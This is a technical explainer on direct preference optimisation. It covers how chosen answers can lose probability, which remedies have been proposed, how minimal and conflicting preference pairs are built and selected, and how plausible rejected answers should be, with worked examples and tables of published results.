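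### How the chosen answer loses probability

The squeezing calculation leaves out half of DPO, since each pair also pushes the chosen answer up. The loss does not require that push to succeed. In the pen example, a rise of 2 in the good answer's log-probability and a fall of 5 in the near miss's gave a loss of 0.403. Suppose instead that the good answer falls by 3 and the near miss by 10:

m = 0.1 × [−3 − (−10)] = 0.7

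The loss is again 0.403, although the good answer is now about 20 times less probable than before training.

That shows only that DPO permits such a fall. If token scores could move independently, the fall would not happen at the first token where the two answers differ. The upward push would raise the chosen token's score by η × (1 − p) and lower every other token's score by η × p, where p is each token's own probability. The downward push would lower the rejected token's score by η × (1 − p) and raise every other token's score by η × p. Together, the two pushes would raise the chosen token's score by η, lower the rejected token's by η and leave the other scores unchanged. With η = 1, the probability of "2" would rise from 0.10 to 0.27 and that of "3" would fall from 0.27 to 0.10.

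Token scores do not move independently, so preference training can lower the chosen answer's probability and shift the lost probability to other answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The paper describes it as benign if those other answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiment used one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single word. They ran SFT on the chosen words, then DPO. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

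| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen word's probability | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |

The first case is harmless because most of the gain went to the same word with different capitals or spacing. In the others, training a model to prefer one word over a similar one made words with a different or opposite meaning more likely.

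The explanation lies in how a model computes scores. It summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden vector h, and it has another list, W, for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product W · h, found by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A DPO update moves h in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected, so the score of any token t changes in proportion to

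W_t · (W_chosen − W_rejected)

Suppose each token's list has only two numbers, one for how negative the word is and one for how ordinary it is as a reply. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 2). Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves (0, 1), so the negativity cancels and the update favours ordinary replies. With the token lists held fixed, a step of 1 raises the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Yes" by 2. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, they end at 0.31, 0.02 and 0.67. The DPO loss goes down because "No" is now nearly 14 times as probable as "Never" instead of 5 times, even though the model now usually answers "Yes".

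For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H⁺ is the sum of the hidden vectors along the chosen answer and H⁻ is the sum along the rejected one, then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

where ‖H⁺‖ is the length of H⁺. A higher score means that the answers are more alike as the model represents them. The derivation treats every hidden vector as something that training can adjust freely, which isn't true of a real model, so the measure depends on experiments for support.

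In one experiment, researchers ran DPO separately on five groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, ranging from the lowest CHES scores to the highest. The probability of the chosen answers fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring group. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the drops. In many of the high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was longer than the chosen one.

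### Refusals that turned into compliance

In the most serious case of displacement, training meant to make models safer made them refuse unsafe requests less often. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, and marked refusals as better than non-refusals. DPO then lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

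For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model had chosen between them. The models were therefore learning to prefer one refusal to another, much as they had learned to prefer "No" to "Never". Refusals were their most likely responses, and the four-option example suggests that penalising one raised the probability of the alternatives, mainly complying.

All of these answers were on-policy, so sampling from the model's own answers does not prevent displacement. Training on more distinct pairs did prevent it. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the models refused more often after training. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more than that, refusal rates fell again. Removing at least 85% of a dataset loses a lot of data, although in this case the rule mostly removed pairs with two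 refusals or two non-refusals, which a developer could have spotted without it.

### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

A related problem is that DPO can make both answers less probable when the rejected one is a near miss that shares almost all its text with the good one. Pal and colleagues described this in 2024, when they proposed a variant of the loss called DPO-Positive. In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) report that DPO made both correct and incorrect calls less probable when they trained models to call software tools. They had created the incorrect calls by having a large model insert one error into each correct call. In one pair, the only difference is that the rejected call gives a function for polygon areas an extra argument, "n": 4.

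The problem comes from the tokens after the point where the two answers differ. The good pen answer and the near miss both have an equals sign after the price. Suppose the model gives that sign a probability of 0.99 after the right price and 0.95 after the wrong one. Training pushes the sign's score up by 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 in the good answer and down by 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 in the near miss. If the two contexts are so similar that each push affects both equally, the score falls by 0.04, and the model becomes less likely to write an equals sign that belongs in both answers. Over a long shared ending, such losses can outweigh the gain on the price itself.

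A lower probability for the whole chosen answer therefore doesn't show that the model has got worse at the part that matters. The model could have learned the right price and become a little less certain of the surrounding text. To find out, a developer would have to track the probability of the decisive token separately.

Cui and colleagues also saw the DPO gradient shrink towards zero, and argue that this happens because the two answers have almost the same probability. But equal probabilities don't make the gradients cancel, because the two pushes act on different scores at the token where the answers differ. The shrinking gradient may instead mean that the model had learned to tell the pairs apart. The researchers switched to Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which compares each answer with a reference point instead of with its partner. Llama 3.1 8B's average score for choosing the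 right tools and arguments rose from 64.7 to 73.4. Their benchmark tables contain no DPO-trained model, so they don't show how much harm the falling probabilities did.

The edit-distance result from Razin and colleagues is a reason to doubt that textual similarity alone is responsible. But the result may not hold for pairs that differ by only one argument in a function call, because answers in UltraFeedback mostly come from different models and even its closest pairs may differ by more than that.

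### Holding the chosen answer up

Several remedies change the loss so that it matters whether the chosen answer rises or falls. The simplest adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer:

L = L_DPO + α × [−log π(y⁺|x)]

DPO-Positive instead subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen answer falls below its starting point. If r⁺ is β times the chosen answer's change in log-probability and r⁻ is the same for the rejected one, the margin becomes

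m = r⁺ − r⁻ − λ × max(0, −r⁺)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, criticise both remedies and propose a third, Bounded-DPO. It replaces the rejected answer's current probability in the DPO loss with a mixture:

π_mix = λ × π(y⁻|x) + (1 − λ) × π_ref(y⁻|x)

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half of the rejected answer's original probability, which limits the gain from suppressing that answer.

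The table compares the losses for the two outcomes in the pen example, with β = 0.1. It also includes the two forms of anchored preference optimisation (APO) described below. Each loss has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Loss | Good answer +2, near miss −5 | Good answer −3, near miss −10 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.403 | 0.403 |
| DPO plus SFT term, α = 1 | 18.403 | 23.403 |
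| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.403 | 1.171 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.568 | 0.815 |
| APO-zero | −0.172 | −0.157 |
| APO-down | −0.118 | −0.243 |

The row for the added SFT term shows why its weight, α, is hard to choose. Cho and colleagues calculate that at α = 1 the term's push on the chosen answer is at least ten times as strong as DPO's, and in their experiments it drove the model far from the reference model. A small α leaves the original problem in place. On the refusal data, Razin and colleagues found that an SFT term stopped refusal rates from falling, but filtering the pairs raised them further.

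In DPO-Positive, pushing the near miss down further can offset the penalty. In the second outcome, if the near miss falls by 25 instead of 10, the margin returns to 0.7, which cancels the penalty. Bounded-DPO prevents this. The margin starts at zero, so if the loss never rises above its starting value, the chosen answer's probability can't fall by a larger factor than the mixture has. At λ = 0.5, it must keep at least half of its original probability. This guarantee applies to a single pair, and training on thousands of pairs at once may not lower the loss on every pair.

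| Test | DPO | DPO plus SFT term | DPO-Positive | Bounded-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.3 | 26.0 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.5 | 26.9 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO came first in all three comparisons, but Cho and colleagues ran each setting only once, so its small leads could be due to chance. *BPO* (2025) instead replaces the difference between the two rewards with the smaller of r⁺ and −r⁻, so a model cannot make up for a falling reward on the chosen answer by suppressing the rejected one. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the DPO loss but changes the optimiser, on the theory that negative updates do most damage in directions where the loss curves sharply.

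### When the chosen answer should fall

All these remedies assume that the chosen answer deserves more probability. If it is worse than what the model would write anyway, as in Geng and colleagues' weak pairs, raising it could do harm. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, therefore propose two losses:

L_zero = −σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻)

L_down = σ(r⁺) − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

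APO-zero pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, which should suit chosen answers that are better than the model's own. APO-down pushes both down, but the rejected one further, and should suit chosen answers that are worse than the model's own.

To test this, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several sets of pairs with the same 32,000 prompts. The table gives the change in its score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over 18 checkpoints. The model scored 41.45 before training.

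| Source of the pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, most of them weaker | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
| Two answers from the model itself | +0.56 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
| The model's answer, and GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 |

The first and last rows fit the prediction, and choosing the wrong loss for the revised answers hurt performance considerably. The middle row is less clear. The researchers count it in favour of APO-zero, whose best checkpoint gained 4.65 points compared with 3.65 for APO-down, but APO-down did better on average. The average is the safer guide because picking the best of 18 checkpoints by their test scores favours a loss whose results vary a lot.

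The quality of the chosen answer can't be the only thing that matters. When GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers from scratch, APO-zero lowered the average score by 2.72 points and DPO lowered it by 6.94, while SFT on the same answers raised it slightly. Still, the results show that a fall in the chosen answer's probability isn't always a fault. A developer needs to know how the chosen answers compare with the model's own before deciding whether to prevent the fall.

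### From one update to a whole training run

The softmax calculation describes a single step. Over thousands of steps the probabilities change, and upward and downward pushes on different answers interact. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, argue that squeezing is a good account of one negative update but can mislead as an account of a full run. They developed a method called endpoint probing to separate the two kinds of push:

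1. Train the model to the end, and have it answer prompts that it has not trained on. These answers are the endpoints.
2. Return to a checkpoint from earlier in the run and calculate the gradient of the SFT loss on the endpoints, L_end.
3. At the same checkpoint, calculate the gradients of the positive and negative parts of the training loss separately, and take the dot product of each with the endpoint gradient:

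δ = ∇L_end · ∇L_part

δ is positive when this part of the update moves the model towards the answers it will eventually give, and negative when it moves the model away from them. Because gradients add, the two values of δ sum to the value for the whole update. The researchers compared δ with the actual effect of single updates and found an almost perfect correlation.

Wang and colleagues first applied the method to a loss that trains on wrong answers alone, and found that its updates consistently led towards the endpoints. With DPO, the role of the negative updates depended on the prompts and on the stage of training. When they trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on new prompts from the same collection, the positive updates mostly determined the final answers, and the negative ones had no clear effect. On prompts from a different collection, the positive updates led towards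 the endpoints early in training, while the negative ones led away from them. Later the roles reversed, and the negative updates shaped the answers. The same late shift occurred in Qwen3-1.7B.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this is how negative examples help DPO generalise beyond its training data. The second collection, HH-RLHF, also consists of requests for help, so it is only mildly out-of-domain. An endpoint is where the model finished, which may not be a good answer.

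A further experiment suggests that either push can be useful even when its δ is negative. Removing the negative updates early in DPO, or the positive ones late, lowered the model's win rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that whichever push opposes the endpoints restrains the other. The role of negative updates late in training is in slight tension with the advice from Olmo 3's developers to stop preference training early, although "late" here means late in runs that Wang and colleagues had already tuned.

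The pattern was different in reinforcement learning, where the researchers tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which can give each token its own advantage. In both, positive updates pushed towards the endpoints throughout and negative updates pushed away about as strongly, so the total stayed close to zero. Wang and colleagues think the penalties keep the model exploring alternatives instead of settling on the outputs it currently makes most likely. Another possible cause is that a model's failed attempts share much of their text with its final answers, so pushing down the failures also pushes down the shared text. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) addresses this kind of side effect in GRPO with a score that identifies harmful tokens before each update.

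Wang and colleagues then used their findings to adjust the strength of the penalties during training. For DPO, they gradually shifted weight from the positive updates to the negative ones. For PPO and GRPO, they tried several schedules, including one that strengthens the penalties as the share of questions the model gets right on every attempt rises. Averaged over three runs, the adjusted methods beat the standard ones in every reported comparison. But some schedules weaken the penalties and others strengthen them, so the results support tuning the strength of negative updates more than they support any one schedule.

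## Should the two answers in a pair differ in only one respect?

The label on a preference pair records which answer is better, but not why. If the answers differ in several ways, training has to divide the credit among all the differences, including those that have nothing to do with quality. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Two versions of the pen pair, with the same rejected answer in each, show how it arises:

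- Minimal pair: "12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × £2 = £8" over "12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × £3 = £12."
- Loose pair: "Great question! You need four packs at £2 each, so the answer is £8" over "12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × £3 = £12."

In the minimal pair, the answers differ only in the price and the resulting total. In the loose pair, they also differ in five other ways: the chosen answer opens with a compliment, addresses the reader as "you", spells out "four", leaves out the arithmetic signs and is longer.

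Suppose, as a simplification, that the margin m in direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a sum of weights, one for each feature that the chosen answer has and the rejected one lacks. The weights start at zero, and each update raises all of them by the same amount. In the minimal pair, the price is the only such feature, so its weight is 0.7 when m reaches 0.7. The loose pair has six such features, so the weight on the price is only about 0.12 at that point. The factor σ(−m) has reduced the size of the updates equally in both cases, but the model has learned far less about the price from the loose pair.

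A larger dataset can fix some of this. Suppose that only the chosen answer has the right price in each of 1,000 pairs. If the compliment appears in the chosen answer in 500 pairs and in the rejected answer in the other 500, training encourages and discourages it about equally, while the model keeps learning to use the right price. If the compliment appears in 900 chosen answers and 100 rejected ones, training encourages it 800 more times than it discourages it, compared with 1,000 for the price. The model then learns to flatter almost as fast as it learns to use the right price. Irrelevant differences that vary at random mostly slow training down, but when an irrelevant feature appears mainly in chosen answers, the model learns it, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

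### Revising the model's own answer

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built closer pairs by having one model edit another's answers. Their method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), starts with an answer from the model they want to train, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They ask a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, to act as a teacher and make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The original becomes the rejected answer and the revision the chosen one.

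In one example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama writes at one point that only two are in Paris, and the revision corrects the number. But the revision also adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital", which doesn't correct any error. A reviser told to improve three qualities at once will often change more than one thing.

The researchers compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs, all starting from the same 32,000 prompts. The last column shows how many of the distinct tokens in a pair appear in both answers, on average.

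| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43% |
| On-policy, judged | The better of two Llama answers | The worse of the two | 39% |
| Off-policy, judged | The better of two answers from other models | The worse of the two | 18% |
| Stronger preferred | GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24% |

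Turning one answer into the other took an average of 1,108 single-character edits for CLAIR's pairs and 1,258 for the on-policy pairs. By this measure, CLAIR's revisions are only slightly closer to the originals than a second answer from Llama would be, so its pairs are minimal only compared with the others.

The next table shows the best gain from each dataset on two versions of MixEval-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2. "Best method" means the best of five training methods, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers alone and the two forms of anchored preference optimisation (APO).

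| Dataset | June 2024, DPO | June 2024, best method | August 2024, DPO | August 2024, best method | AlpacaEval 2, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 | +7.65 (APO-zero) | +5.05 | +5.95 (APO-zero) | +5.08 (APO-zero) |
| On-policy, judged | +4.00 | +4.65 (APO-zero) | +5.20 | +5.35 (APO-zero) | +7.63 (APO-down) |
| Off-policy, judged | +1.10 | +2.70 (APO-down) | +4.30 | +4.80 (APO-down) | +2.94 (DPO) |
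| Stronger preferred | −5.00 | +2.45 (SFT) | −3.10 | +5.05 (SFT) | +6.99 (SFT) |

The most informative comparison is between the first and last rows. In both datasets, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers and Llama wrote the rejected ones, but for CLAIR, GPT-4-turbo revised Llama's answer instead of starting afresh. On the June questions, training on the "stronger preferred" pairs made the model worse with every method that used the rejected answers, while SFT on the chosen answers alone improved it by 2.45 points. The model could therefore learn from the chosen answers, and the harm came from contrasting them with Llama's.

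That result doesn't fit well with Pan and colleagues' argument that contrast helps mainly by bringing in better chosen answers. Likelihood displacement doesn't easily explain it either, because D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers changed in very similar ways during training on CLAIR's pairs and on the unrevised answers. They think that preference training exploits any difference that lowers the loss, and that more of the differences in CLAIR's pairs were relevant to quality.

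The evidence that revisions beat ordinary on-policy pairs is much weaker. CLAIR's lead was 3.0 points on the June questions but only 0.6 on the August questions. With plain DPO, CLAIR did worse than the on-policy pairs on both sets, though only slightly on the August one. DPO tends to make both answers less probable when they are nearly identical, which APO-zero counteracts. This could explain the low June score, but it's unclear why DPO did so well on the August questions. The June version has 988 questions, so chance alone could move a score by a point or two, and each score is the best of 18 checkpoints.

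The datasets also rank differently on AlpacaEval 2, where the on-policy pairs come first and SFT on GPT-4-turbo's answers comes second. The researchers trust MixEval-Hard more because its questions have known answers, while AlpacaEval 2 relies on a model's judgement. But CLAIR's 7.65-point gain on MixEval-Hard was uneven. More than half of it came from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions on which the model's score rose from 34.3 to 49.2, while its score on the MMLU questions fell from 43.7 to 39.0.

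### Measuring the useful part of a difference

A developer with a large pool of answers needs a way to find good pairs without paying a stronger model to revise them. Huang and Goyal proposed a score for this, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

DCRM = [σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − 0.5] / (e + p + 1)

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are a reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. The edit distance e is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other, and p is the absolute difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under the reference model. The 1 prevents division by zero. The numerator stands for the differences a developer wants, and the denominator stands for all the differences between the answers.

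Suppose a reward model gives both right pen answers 0.14 and the near miss 0.10. The top of the fraction is then σ(0.04) − 0.5, or 0.010, for either pair. The minimal pair needs two token changes, and its log-probabilities are −20 and −19:

DCRM = 0.010 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.0025

The loose pair needs 16 changes, counting each word, number and symbol as a token. If the chatty answer has a log-probability of −36, then p is 17:

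DCRM = 0.010 / (16 + 17 + 1) ≈ 0.0003

The loose pair scores less than an eighth as much as the minimal pair, although the reward model measures the same improvement in both. The measure is crude because it counts harmless rewording as noise. It also treats whatever the reward model rewards as useful, so if the reward model rewards compliments, a compliment will raise the score.

Huang and Goyal trained small chat models with DPO on many datasets built from the same 60,000 prompts. A dataset's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, more strongly than the reward margin (0.43), the edit distance (−0.51) or the log-probability gap (−0.55) alone. That correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation in gains, and on MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations, the correlation was 0.20. The datasets with the highest DCRM also tended to contain the student's own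 answers, so part of the correlation may reflect the benefit of on-policy data.

A better test is to change only how the pairs are selected. The usual method pairs the answers with the highest and lowest rewards out of five. The researchers instead chose the pair with the highest DCRM. When LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained on its own answers, this reduced the average edit distance between paired answers from 434 tokens to 356 and raised the AlpacaEval score from 22.8 to 24.8. With answers pooled from two other models, the score rose from 21.7 to 24.5. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat gained only 0.1 and 0.6 points in the same two comparisons.

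A model learns little from a pair of similar answers unless they also differ in quality. When Huang and Goyal dropped the reward margin and picked the two most similar answers, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat improved only from 12.6 to 14.8, compared with 22.4 when they selected pairs by the full score. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had a judge choose between answers from many models, most of them very capable, and the resulting pairs worked poorly. They suspect that the chosen and rejected answers were too alike in quality, and they found it critical to choose pairs with a larger difference.

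### Why does labelling by source fail in some cases and work in others?

Huang and Goyal also tested labelling answers by source, using pairs with one answer from Mistral-7B-Instruct and one from the stronger Gemma-2-9B-IT. In one dataset, a reward model chose the better answer in each pair, and picked Gemma's about 70% of the time. In another, they used the same answers but always marked Gemma's as chosen. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

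| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MixEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 8.9 | 23.3 | 24.6 |
| Reward model picks the chosen answer | 14.1 | 10.6 | 22.2 | 25.7 |
| Gemma's answer always chosen | 13.3 | 6.7 | 18.6 | 20.6 |

The AlpacaEval column corrects for length. Without that correction, always choosing Gemma lowered the model's win rate from 10.4% to 9.0%.

Part of the damage must come from wrong labels, since the reward model preferred Mistral's answer in about 30% of the pairs. But the model also learned Gemma's style. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most after training, the researchers classed five as emoji, and most of the others made text bold or formed bullet points. Several of these tokens were much more common in Gemma's answers than in Mistral's. The reward model's labels offset some of the push towards Gemma's style, because Gemma's answer was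 the rejected one in those 30% of pairs. With fixed labels, Gemma's style was always on the chosen side, like a compliment that appears in every chosen pen answer.

A second check supports this explanation. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between two answers and counted those that were both relevant to quality and in the right direction. In the pairs for LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, 39.9% of the differences qualified with the reward model's labels and 36.3% with fixed labels. When they compared the student's answers before and after training, 34.2% of the differences qualified with the reward model's labels and 23.3% with fixed labels. The gap between the two labeling methods was therefore 3.6 percentage points in the training data and 10.9 points in the student's answers.

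Source labels also lowered the AlpacaEval score of LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, from 14.15 to 10.31. Huang and Goyal are inconsistent about which pairs caused the drop. They attribute it to Gemma over Mistral in their main results, but to Gemma over Llama-3-8B in their appendix, where they report a rise to 17.79 for Gemma over Mistral. Arena-Hard scores went up in both cases, so the drop is weaker evidence of harm than the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

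The method can fail even when the chosen answers are clearly better. In another experiment, the chosen answers were human-written solutions to GSM8K problems, and the rejected ones came from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat itself. After DPO, the model's accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. It had learned to write more digits, like the human-written solutions, and often repeated nonsensical calculations.

Yet in delta learning, Geng and colleagues also labelled pairs by which model wrote each answer, and their student's GSM8K score rose. The most likely reason is that they took both answers from neighbouring sizes of one model family, such as Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. Models in a family have the same developer and similar training, so they probably share much of their style, and the difference between their answers is more often one of quality. Gemma and Mistral come from different developers, as do GPT-4-turbo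 and Llama, whose unrevised answers worked so badly as pairs in the CLAIR comparison. The original Tülu 3 pairs mixed answers from several families and still worked well, but a judge had labelled each pair individually, so no family's style was always chosen.

Other differences between the experiments may matter too. GPT-4o agreed with the Qwen size labels in 80.5% of pairs, which suggests fewer wrong labels than for Gemma and Mistral. The student Tülu-3-8B-SFT had not yet been through preference training, whereas the LLaMA students were finished chat models with less left to gain. Geng and colleagues also saw only small gains in general quality when they trained finished Llama models.

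Taking both answers from the same model family doesn't guarantee success either. Tülu got worse after training on pairs that preferred Qwen 72B's answers to Qwen 32B's, and Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after training on pairs from two Qwen models of very different sizes. To isolate the effect of family, a researcher could train two copies of the same student, one on same-family pairs and the other on cross-family pairs, with the same quality delta and share of wrong labels.

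### Answers that are better in one way and worse in another

Differences in quality can also conflict. A friendly answer with the wrong price has a better tone than a plain answer with the right price, but it is less accurate. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied datasets in which each label refers to a single aspect of quality. Such labels are easier to collect than overall judgements because the judge applies only one criterion. But in UltraFeedback, which rates answers on several aspects, they found explicit conflicts in nearly 30% of the samples.

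Their remedy is to measure the conflict in each pair and train only on pairs with little of it. They train a small reward model for each aspect and use it to score the pairs that have labels for other aspects. For a pair labelled on aspect k, the preference divergence is:

PD = −(sum of r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) over every aspect except k)

Each difference is rescaled to between −1 and 1. A positive PD means the other aspects, taken together, favour the rejected answer, while a negative PD means they support the label.

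Suppose the aspects are friendliness, correctness and clarity, and a judge of friendliness prefers the wrong answer "Great question! You need four packs at £3 each, so the answer is £12" to a plain, correct one. If the chosen answer is 1.0 worse on correctness and 0.1 worse on clarity, PD is 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the pair should be dropped. If instead the friendly answer has the right price and the plain one has the wrong price, the chosen answer is 1.0 better on correctness. PD is then −1.0 + 0.1 = −0.9, so the pair is worth keeping.

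Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback pairs with one aspect label each. The scores are from AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

| Training data for DPO | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| All pairs | 21.1 |
| All pairs, relabelled by average rating | 22.2 |
| A random 30% of pairs | 19.6 |
| The 30% with the lowest PD | 26.1 |

Selection helped more as conflicts became more common. When the conflict level was 30% instead of 10%, training on every pair gave 16.4, while training on the selected 30% of pairs still gave 24.7. Training on the pairs with the highest PD left the model worse than it was before DPO. The selected pairs also did better than the full dataset in a test on Taobao Live, a shopping service.

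This method tends to select pairs that differ in several ways at once, all in the same direction, rather than minimal pairs. The two answers in the minimal pen pair are equally friendly and equally clear, so the pair has a PD of zero when labelled for correctness and could easily be left out. When every difference is one the developer wants, it matters less which one training reinforces. The selected pairs probably also have a larger quality delta, because a large advantage on several aspects makes PD more negative. Some of the gain may therefore come from the larger delta rather than the lack of conflict.

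### Other ways to keep the rest the same

A developer can build a minimal pair for a web-browsing AI agent from two attempts at the same task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, recommends finding attempts that reached the same page and then took different actions, one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For example, if the task calls for high priority, the chosen action sets a form's priority field to "High" and the rejected one sets it to "Low". The goal and the page are the same, so the pair differs in only one decision. Pairing the two whole attempts would also penalise every correct step in the failed one.

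Researchers can also make a pair by damaging a good answer. Geng and colleagues suggest this because introducing a known fault can be easier than writing a better answer. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, tried the idea on models that generate images from text. They took professional photographs, used one program to find the most eye-catching regions and used another to repaint those regions, usually less well. They treated the original photograph as the chosen image and the damaged copy as the rejected one.

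Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 in two stages, first moving its images closer to real photographs and then using 512 of the damaged pairs. This raised its score from 5.98 to 7.33 on HPSv3, an automatic estimate of how much people would like an image. The first stage alone gave 6.83, and the damaged pairs alone gave only 6.11. A version trained by an image form of DPO on 851,000 pairs scored 6.80.

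Keeping the rest of the image the same made little difference. When the researchers replaced each damaged copy with a new image generated from the photograph's caption, the model still scored 7.09, and the two versions tied on PickScore, another automatic measure. A photograph and a generated image differ in many ways, but the aim here was to make the model's images more like the photographs in most of those ways.

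## How plausible should the rejected answer be?

However closely two answers match in form, a developer still has to decide how bad the rejected one should be. That decision involves two quantities that are easy to confuse. The quality delta is how much worse the rejected answer really is. Plausibility is how easily a person, a reward model or the model in training could take it for a good answer. Here are four possible rejected answers to the pen question, each to be paired with "12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × £2 = £8":

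| Rejected answer | Plausibility | Quality delta |
|---|---|---|
| "12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × £3 = £12" | High | Large: the total is wrong |
| "12 pens cost £8" | High | Small: right, but without working |
| "200p, 200p, 200p, 200p, so 800p" | Low | Small: right, but oddly put |
| The paragraph about ink | Low | Large: it doesn't answer the question |

The confusion arises because developers often measure quality with a reward model, which can give a plausible wrong answer a high score. The reward margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. The near miss may get a small margin because it looks right, but "12 pens cost £8" is a right answer and may get the same margin. A set of small-margin pairs can therefore contain near misses, near ties and pairs whose labels are swapped. A program that checks only the total would separate the near miss from the two right answers.

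### Training a model to be convincingly wrong

Di, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* that rejected answers should be as plausible as possible. Such answers lie close to the boundary between right and wrong, like Winston's near misses and the tempting options in Likra. *HPS* (2025) makes the argument theoretically, with a loss whose optimum maximises the margin between the preferred answer and the closest rejected one.

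Convincing mistakes are hard to produce on demand, because a model that reasons coherently tends to reach the right answer. Di and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to make them, in four steps:

1. They trained a reward model on pairs of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems.
2. They trained a generator, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and a reversed reward that favours wrong answers.
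3. They sampled right answers from the model they wanted to improve, and used the generator's output as the rejected answers.
4. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The reversed reward has three cases:

- Broken format: −1
- Correct format, right answer: λ_c × C
- Correct format, wrong answer: 1 + λ_r × R + λ_c × C

R is the reward model's score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. C is another model's rating of the reasoning, also between 0 and 1, based on criteria such as relevance and whether the steps support the conclusion. The weights λ_r and λ_c are positive. The format check also requires real mathematical working, so the generator can't get a reward by leaving out the answer or writing nonsense.

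Suppose both weights are 0.5. A near miss with R = 0.93 and C = 0.92 earns 1 + 0.465 + 0.46, or about 1.92. A muddled wrong answer with R = 0.07 and C = 0.33 earns 1.20. The good pen answer earns at most 0.5, and the paragraph about ink earns −1. GRPO then makes the near miss more likely than any of the others.

The researchers tested the resulting pairs on three models that had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives plain averages over seven benchmarks, five in mathematics and two in science. (The paper's own averages are lower because they divide the sum of the seven scores by eight.)

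| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.3 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| RL, then SFT on wrong reasoning | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
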